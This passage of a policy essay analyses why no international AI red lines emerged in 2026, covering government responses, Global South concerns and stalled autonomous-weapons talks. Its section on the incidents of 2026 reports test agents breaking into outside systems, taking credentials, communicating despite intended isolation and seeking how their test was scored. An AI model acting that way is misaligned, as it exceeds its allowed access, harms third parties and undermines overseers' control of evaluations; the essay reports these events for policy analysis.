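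The blinding-laser protocol belongs to the CCW, the same convention under which talks on autonomous weapons stalled in 2026. States adopted the protocol in 1995 despite a consensus rule and three wary military powers. The ban was narrow and the weapon was of limited value, so it is a better precedent for a rule on AI in nuclear launch than for a cap on AI training.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and later entered part of OpenAI's research network.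 OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and they seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR said that, except where noted, the cuts did not matter to its conclusions.

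Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the first break-in in April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems. By the time of the report, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

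The two companies reported harm to data, credentials and servers, but not to people. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world. Anthropic, however, thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because its instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

### What governments did next

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, members of the US House of Representatives presented a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). On 3 September, a Democrat and a Republican announced a bill on security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) linked that bill to the breach too.

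After an American company's AI agents attacked another company, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their agents cause, as makers of other faulty products do. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said companies could stop feeling "morally bound" by the previous day's White House accord. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next. The senators also disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

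On 2 December, House Democrats said they planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules because of the hacks. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

The White House accord's provision against unintended hacking also looks like a response to the summer's events. The incidents had less effect internationally, although Türk mentioned such escapes in his September speech, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel later that month.

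At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres mentioned recent cyberattacks and AI systems behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", dpa-AFX reported. He wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). But the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* noted.

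It is too early to say that the incidents failed to produce a treaty. Early December was only four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the fastest treaty in the table took five months. A fairer test is whether governments had ordered work on a treaty. They ordered work on the Chernobyl conventions within a month of the accident, but nobody had ordered anything similar for AI by December.

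### Why the incidents did not lead to a mandate

The damage was small, but a larger attack of the same kind might not have led to a treaty. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the attack cost $8 billion worldwide. Governments strengthened their national cyber agencies and clarified some norms of state behaviour, but did not write a treaty in response.

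The 2026 incidents were also hard to picture, because the victims were servers and OpenAI took more than a month to publish a full account. But the public did care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is better evidence of concern about AI than the election result alone. However, the question combined AI with data centres, which people may object to because of their electricity use, so we cannot tell from the poll how many voters had rogue agents in mind.

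I find it more convincing that the incidents seemed to call for better security, which companies could improve without a treaty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Afterwards the company tightened its controls and delayed some training. An American company had caused the problem, and American law could deal with it. Similarly, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed how the United States regulated nuclear plants but led to no treaty, since little radiation escaped and the obvious failures were domestic.

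Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the attack exposed the limits of voluntary safety practices in general. But he was asking Congress for enforceable standards, and an argument for national law does not by itself explain why other countries must agree to the same rule.

No international remedy was ready either. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues had advised governments to prepare treaty texts with agreed red lines for use after a crisis. When the crisis came in July, advocates had lists of subjects rather than treaty texts. The red line on cyberattacks in the 2024 Beijing statement concerns systems that can, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The agents clearly acted on their own, but it is debatable whether the damage was serious enough, so campaigners could not simply say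 AI had crossed an agreed line.

Autonomous weapons offer a check on all this, because there was a proposal to negotiate rules on them and they had reportedly killed three Ukrainians in August. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the CCW conference still did not open negotiations in November because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Three deaths may not stand out in a war that has killed so many, but the larger problem was that one of the governments fighting it could block the decision.

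### When a disaster makes agreement harder

A catastrophe could also produce bad rules. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The resolution did not define terrorism, and human rights groups later accused some governments of using the resolution against their opponents. After an AI catastrophe, the Council could again impose binding rules faster than any treaty conference if none of its five permanent members used a veto, but it would probably have to write them without agreed definitions.

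Rules made after a disaster can cause another. The historian George Hilton argued that lifeboats and rafts added after the *Titanic* sank made the *Eastland*, an already unstable steamer, top-heavy. It rolled over in Chicago in 1915, and 844 people died. A hurried AI rule might similarly prevent a repeat of one failure while making another kind more likely, for instance by forcing developers to abandon tests that would have revealed a dangerous ability.

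Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance. They note that the new financial rules after the 2008 crisis came mostly from rich countries and that poorer countries had little say. They sensibly recommend preparing in advance, but preparation depends on the same governments that were unwilling to negotiate in 2026.

Blame is a bigger threat to an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments argued about the origin of COVID-19 instead of cooperating. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power plant, and Moscow soon had to admit the accident. An AI attack that passes through rented servers in several countries leaves no such evidence of its origin. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach on the 16th, four days before OpenAI's investigation connected its agents to it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company,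 Beijing might have spent those days assuming that Washington had ordered the attack.

The kind of disaster therefore matters as much as its size. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis that hurts all the major powers alike, as the financial crisis did, offers the best prospects for agreement. An accident that damaged American and Chinese networks at the same time, with a cause both countries could verify, would make a mandate considerably more likely, especially for rules on AI behaviour, where sceptics ask for evidence of harm. An attack by one side's agents on the other could make a mandate less likely. Waiting for a disaster makes no sense for a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, because such a launch might leave few governments to sign the ban.

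## Development priorities of the Global South

Few developing countries build frontier AI, but they hold most of the seats at the United Nations. Their governments wanted access to AI, and their suspicion that safety rules were a way to withhold it influenced what UN meetings discussed. But these concerns probably did not block an agreement on red lines, because many of the same governments want to ban autonomous weapons, and the states that host AI developers could have agreed on limits without developing countries.

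The argument has four premises:

1. Most UN members want to use AI for development.
2. They suspect that safety rules would lock in the lead of the countries that already have it.
3. They therefore withhold support from prohibitions.
4. No agreement is possible without their support.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The suspicion comes partly from experience with nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, while all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967 that had no article on disarmament. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons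 pressed for one.

Many of these states came to feel cheated. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, which many developing countries considered a breach of Article IV. The five recognised nuclear powers still have nearly 12,000 warheads, far fewer than in the 1980s, but they have not disarmed. India never joined the treaty and calls it discriminatory.

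In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it.

The parallel is closest when a cap on training is set below what the leaders have already done. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, would let people keep using models already trained above its limit, but a country without such a model could not train its own. A cap above the current frontier would instead let others catch up, because the leaders would eventually have to stop.

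The nuclear bargain is also harder to copy for AI. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, but a frontier model is the same peaceful technology that developing countries want. A ban on certain uses would still give them access to that technology, but a limit on capability might not.

Nearly all developing countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their resentment, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Most developing countries had no prospect of building a bomb and were safer if their neighbours gave up the option too.

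### Safety language in the Global Digital Compact

The best direct evidence of this suspicion comes from Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the talks for the Global Digital Compact. The compact is the non-binding agreement of September 2024 in which UN members decided to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI. Dwan told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had resisted language on AI safety and had asked, as she put it, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" Some feared another non-proliferation treaty.

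Dwan traces the demand for access to the recession after 2008 and to COVID-19, which had set back development in many places and left governments hoping AI would help them catch up. She does not name the countries that objected, and her account is one participant's recollection. The objection was not universal. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* lists Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the countries that had signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier AI risks a year earlier.

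She also says that a new consensus has been growing since the talks that the UN should discuss safety and risk management. This fits figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He connects the rise in concern with incidents in which AI models broke into websites. But a speech can mention AI's risks without asking for a prohibition, so the count is better evidence of attention than of support for red lines.

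### What governments asked for

Developing countries' joint statements put access to AI first. In September 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc that now has 134 members, met in Havana and rejected technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is mainly a development plan that includes safeguards. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies called for AI governance centred on the UN and for fair access to the technology.

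India had the best opportunity to put red lines on the agenda because it hosted the February 2026 AI summit, where the Global Call's organisers had hoped for a first set. The summit's declaration instead took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and called for a shared collection of testing tools, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Both are voluntary. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, said the US government's endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

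India may not have wanted strict rules for its companies in the first place, since its own 2025 AI guidelines are also non-binding. The desire for access may therefore not fully explain why it gave up prohibitions. Brazil took a different approach at home. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* notes that a risk-based AI bill was awaiting consideration by Brazil's lower house. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 bans several uses outright, including social scoring by public authorities.

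Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for the bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Writing in a personal capacity, he calls the push for clear rules a natural response by states that want to protect their sovereignty from a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". This suggests that he wants more than access to AI.

### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

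*UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. He presumably meant the smaller forums outside the UN, because all UNESCO members had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2024 a UN advisory body had counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives.

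Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the first premise but not the third, since a government can want computers and trained staff more than a ban and still vote for the ban.

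According to Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, the organisers framed the session on safety around making national rules compatible, so delegates spent little time on what safety means. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. South Africa wanted rules that reflect conditions in developing countries, and Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

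*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) accepts that deception and help with biological weapons are legitimate concerns, but argues that many of the harms Africans already experience come from how people deploy ordinary systems. For example, credit-scoring software may exclude workers without formal records, and an automated welfare system may offer no appeal. The UN's scientific panel found that translation systems had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that tests of a model's ability to help with weapons are not designed to catch.

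Orembo's argument may explain the South's limited interest in red lines better than fear of exclusion does. Most of the harms she describes call for local testing, courts and a right of appeal. An absolute ban would not, for example, make a translation more accurate. Bans on mass surveillance or social scoring would address some of her concerns, but the red lines in the 2024 Beijing statement all concern AI behaviour.

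The Dialogue ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" governance system (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)), but with no reported decision to open any negotiations.

### The Bridgetown summit

The summit in Barbados on 23 November gave safety more prominence. According to UN News, Guterres's proposed risk management framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, and would help countries put these into practice. He wanted it ready within a year, but his term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Gill said before the summit that the framework was not meant to be uniform global regulation.

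Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted firmer rules than that. According to UN News, she agreed at the summit that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also thought her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off a model in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Her idea resembles the importing country's right of refusal under the Cartagena Protocol.

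A country as small as Barbados has little bargaining power with an AI company, which is one reason Caribbean governments want to act together. Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, said in September that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, would carry more weight than 15 separate ones (Jamaica Information Service, *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI*, 2026).

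African officials have stressed the need to test AI models. At the UN in September, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years. He said "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial" and offered to host shared testing for the region (KT Press, *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI*, 2026). The need is greatest in the poorest countries. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

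The United Arab Emirates, also a member of the Group of 77, came to Bridgetown as an AI producer and presented its own Falcon models (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)). If training were limited, the Emirates could have to give up models they are already building, whereas Rwanda would give up at most a distant possibility of building them.

Guterres has proposed a fund, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Berliner Zeitung reported that the summit's closing statement named no donors, and it found no evidence of commitments from the US or Chinese governments. The target is about 1.4% of what four American companies spent on capital projects between July and September. At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 700 for each member of the Group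 of 77, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The fund could pay for training and testing centres, but it would not give most countries their own frontier model.

### Prohibitions that developing countries support

Many developing countries supported weapons bans, which suggests that they did not resist prohibitions as such. Governments across Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa called in 2023 and 2024 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though India voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023. Developing countries also supplied most of the votes for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty.

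Countries in the Global South have also accepted strict limits on themselves. Latin American states banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and African states adopted a similar treaty in 1996. Members of these treaties give up the same weapons as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they drafted the terms themselves and asked the nuclear powers to promise in return never to use such weapons against them.

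AI red lines differ in whom they would restrain and what they would cost countries without frontier developers. The following entries are rough judgements.

| Red line | Whom it would mainly restrain | What most developing countries would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Nine nuclear-armed states | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces that can build or buy them | A weapon they might want later |
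| Unauthorised self-copying | Frontier developers | Almost nothing |
| Releasing models that help with biological weapons | Developers, especially those that publish their models | Some free models that they could adapt |
| Training above a set size | Frontier developers and any later entrants | Better models, and perhaps the chance to build their own |
| Mass surveillance | All governments | A tool that some of their governments use |

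The suspicion about access is therefore reasonable for limits on training and on downloadable models, but it hardly applies to the first three rows of the table. Resistance to a ban on mass surveillance would have more to do with governments' power over their own citizens than with development.

Who writes a proposal for red lines may matter to countries in the Global South as much as what it says. Western and Chinese scientists wrote the Beijing statement, and the three organisers of the Global Call are based in rich countries, though Maria Ressa, who announced it, is Filipino. China has noticed that countries in the Global South want a larger role. At its AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it promoted open models and capacity-building for them (EIN Presswire, *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026), and it presents its proposed world AI organisation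 as another way for them to gain access to AI.

### A veto or a price

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has 69% of the seats in the UN General Assembly, where even the most important decisions need only two thirds of the members voting. If the whole group had wanted a mandate to negotiate red lines, it could have passed one over the objections of every rich country. Its members did not try, probably in part because they cared more about access to AI. American opposition was another reason.

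The group had no such power over an agreement between the states that host AI developers. If the United States and China had wanted to ban unauthorised self-copying, they could have done so without support from Rwanda or Brazil. A wider treaty would have needed more support, but negotiators have used funding to win such support before. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, yet China and India at first stayed out. In 1990 the protocol's members created a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance, with $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

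Bargaining over what poorer countries receive for joining a treaty can take time, as the unfinished annex to the WHO pandemic agreement shows. In those talks, poorer countries want a fair share of the vaccines that companies develop from pathogens those countries supply. Similar demands could delay an AI treaty by years if negotiators left them to the end.

Developing countries' demands would depend on the red line. They would have little reason to ask for money in return for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They would probably want guaranteed access to the best permitted models, a share of computing power and a seat on the body that sets the limit in return for a cap on training. After their experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would also have good reason to want these terms written into the AI treaty, with dates and amounts, before they gave anything up.

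## No group of states to lead the way

Governments that wanted a weapons treaty have twice avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating outside it. Canada led the first effort, which produced the landmine treaty of 1997, and Norway led the second, which produced the cluster-munition treaty of 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. If a few determined governments, often called champion states, can make a treaty without the major powers, then American opposition does not fully explain why there were no AI red lines, because other countries could have gone ahead.

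This explanation works fairly well for bans on how governments use AI, but badly for limits on frontier models, because the countries that might have gone ahead do not build such models.

### Ottawa and Oslo

In May 1996 the members of the CCW finished revising their rules on landmines. Armies could still lay antipersonnel mines, as long as detectors could find them and some types destroyed themselves after a time. Fifty governments met in Ottawa that October to discuss going further. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return by December 1997 to sign a complete ban, a deadline he had not cleared with most of the other delegations.

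Austria drafted the landmine treaty. To take a full part in the final talks, governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban, so opponents could only observe. The rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The conference did not accept these terms and adopted the treaty without American support. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profit groups, attended the talks and lobbied delegations. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize that year with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

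Norway used the same method ten years later. Israel had fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that November the states in the CCW failed to agree to negotiate on them. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setback in the CCW | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| First meeting of the new process | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
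| Some of the lead states | Canada, Austria, Belgium, Norway, South Africa | Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru |
| Adoption | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 |
| States that signed when it opened | 122 | 94 |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |

Both treaties affected countries that never joined. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and its forces hardly used them in the following decades. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But this restraint did not last once the weapons seemed useful again. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

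### The consensus rule

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Many other forums can settle disputes by majority vote.

Supporters of strong treaties have used the rule too. After the Oslo process, the United States and other military powers wanted a weaker agreement within the CCW that would have let them keep newer models of cluster munitions. About 50 states refused it in November 2011, and it failed.

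The CCW last adopted new restrictions on weapons themselves in the 1990s, when it banned blinding lasers in 1995 and revised its rules on mines in 1996. Its newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, but that protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting and does not ban a weapon. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the Guardian reported that the CCW had adopted no new law on weapons for 30 years, which is accurate only if the 2003 protocol is not counted.

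### The text that went to Geneva

In 2023 the CCW's members asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The wording left open whether the result would be binding, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could take part. The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it over three years.

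The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its report describes what an autonomous weapon is, says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the United States and Russia insisted on cuts. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. It also refers only to the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. RBC-Ukraine reported that the two delegations spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

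Delegates to the November conference had a draft, though a weakened one, while governments interested in red lines for general-purpose AI had nothing comparable.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027, with 25 days of talks and a draft by the end of the year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Their proposal relied on the expert group's text for prohibitions and listed none itself. Four of the seven had helped lead the Oslo process, and Belgium had helped lead the Ottawa process, so these states knew how to make a treaty outside the CCW.

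On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. Negotiators then worked from his version.

### The conference of 16 to 21 November

Russia began obstructing before the conference opened. The week before, two annual meetings under the CCW's existing protocols ended without an agenda because Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day. It also wanted any member to be able to cut observers off for being "politicised", which Ireland called "a prospective veto" over what they say. Russia's main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and often uses its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States also objected to the Russian conditions.

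On 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute disrupted a conference of only five days, and delegates never formally reviewed the convention, as they had come to do.

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. The next table gives Løvold's account of what happened to it. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

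| Time | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
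| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the words on prohibitions disappear |

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, also said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Delegates told each other in the corridors that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any negotiations.

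The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. It should recommend a legal form for the result in 2028, and a binding protocol remains an option, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". But the group must again work by consensus, and so must the meeting that receives its recommendation, which gives Russia at least two more chances to refuse.

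### What Russia and the United States each prevented

To win over both Russia and the United States, treaty supporters had already dropped their demand for a binding result by 2:00 on Saturday. Russia then reportedly rejected even the weaker text. If Russia alone had given way then, the conference might have ordered negotiations on prohibitions, but whether those prohibitions would be legally binding would still have been unsettled.

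American opposition would probably have been the next obstacle to a binding protocol. Like Russia, the United States had argued that existing law was enough, and it preferred voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians acted in bad faith. But the Americans could be constructive without risking a binding protocol, because Russia was already blocking one.

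The American timetable also suggests little interest in a treaty. According to accounts of The Guardian's report, the United States wanted five years to settle a mandate. Since review conferences are held every five years, this would have delayed the decision until about 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal and said states could negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months, which is how long the Oslo process took.

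Removing Russia's objection would therefore have done more to help states agree on a mandate to negotiate than on a binding text. A binding text required either that both governments change their minds or that the other states go ahead without them.

### How many states wanted a treaty

Several counts circulated in 2026, and they measured different things. Campaigners listed 130 countries that had at some time supported a binding instrument. By early September, 76 countries wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian reported more than 100. Most of the convention's 128 members almost certainly wanted new law, but fewer had committed themselves to a particular draft.

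Press accounts contradict themselves about the positions of several important states. Antena 3's summary of The Guardian's report says that European and NATO countries, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. It then lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of binding law.

Earlier national papers help to check the list of opponents, although delegations' instructions may have changed by November. In 2023 Britain, Japan and South Korea joined the United States in proposing draft articles based on existing law, without asking for a treaty, so their place on the list is plausible. France and Germany are harder to classify. They proposed a political declaration in 2017, and in 2022 they joined five other European countries in a paper that proposed outlawing weapons operating completely outside human control but left the legal form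 open. A journalist could fairly have described both governments either as open to a protocol or as content without one.

China has said for years that it could accept a binding ban, but its 2022 paper describes the unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as lethal systems that act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If a system has to meet all these conditions, a ban on China's terms would leave most autonomous drones legal. China's support for a protocol is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the country is willing to accept limits.

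### Voting in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | What the resolution mainly sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
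| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW text, with later negotiations in view |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support stayed roughly level while the requests became more demanding, which is progress for treaty supporters. The five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The 2026 resolution left the next step to the CCW, where Russia could block it, and "an instrument" need not be binding. The General Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty with 113 votes. The 2026 resolution received 163. Some of those states would probably have voted differently on a mandate that bypassed the military powers, but it could have lost 50 votes and still matched the earlier total.

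Article 8 of the convention provided another way round the consensus rule. Any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put that majority at 65, and 70 members had already said that they wanted negotiations, so in principle the champions had enough support for a conference.

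But Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt any protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto, and the states championing a protocol would have to win that argument or negotiate outside the CCW.

### Why the seven stayed

A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would bind few of the armies most likely to use these weapons. The landmine treaty had partly the same weakness, but in 1997 most European governments thought a major land war on their continent was unlikely. In 2026 they were arming against Russia, and several had just left the landmine treaty. Ukraine was using increasingly autonomous drones to defend itself. I suspect this change in European security did more than the consensus rule to keep the seven in the Geneva talks, because governments in a similar position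 had left such talks in 1996 and 2006.

It may also be too early to say that they stayed. Canada acted five months after the setback of May 1996, and Norway opened its talks three months after the setback of November 2006. If that pattern holds, a breakaway group on autonomous weapons could appear in the first half of 2027. Before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process.

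The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028, and treaty opponents can use it to encourage the delay. Similar talks hindered forest diplomacy for decades. But when the CCW offered more talks on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway still began separate negotiations on a treaty.

### The Paris Call

For general-purpose AI, the closest thing to a leading group of states met in Paris on 9 November 2026. President Macron's guests, some of whom joined online, included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to ABC Color. Two of these countries, Canada and Norway, had led the breakaways from the CCW. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the American treasury secretary also took part.

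The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Evaluators would look at help with cyberattacks and with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and at loss of control. The signatories also agreed to:

- publish test results that are not sensitive in a shared public collection
- strengthen early warnings about serious incidents
- open confidential channels for whistleblowers
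- clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

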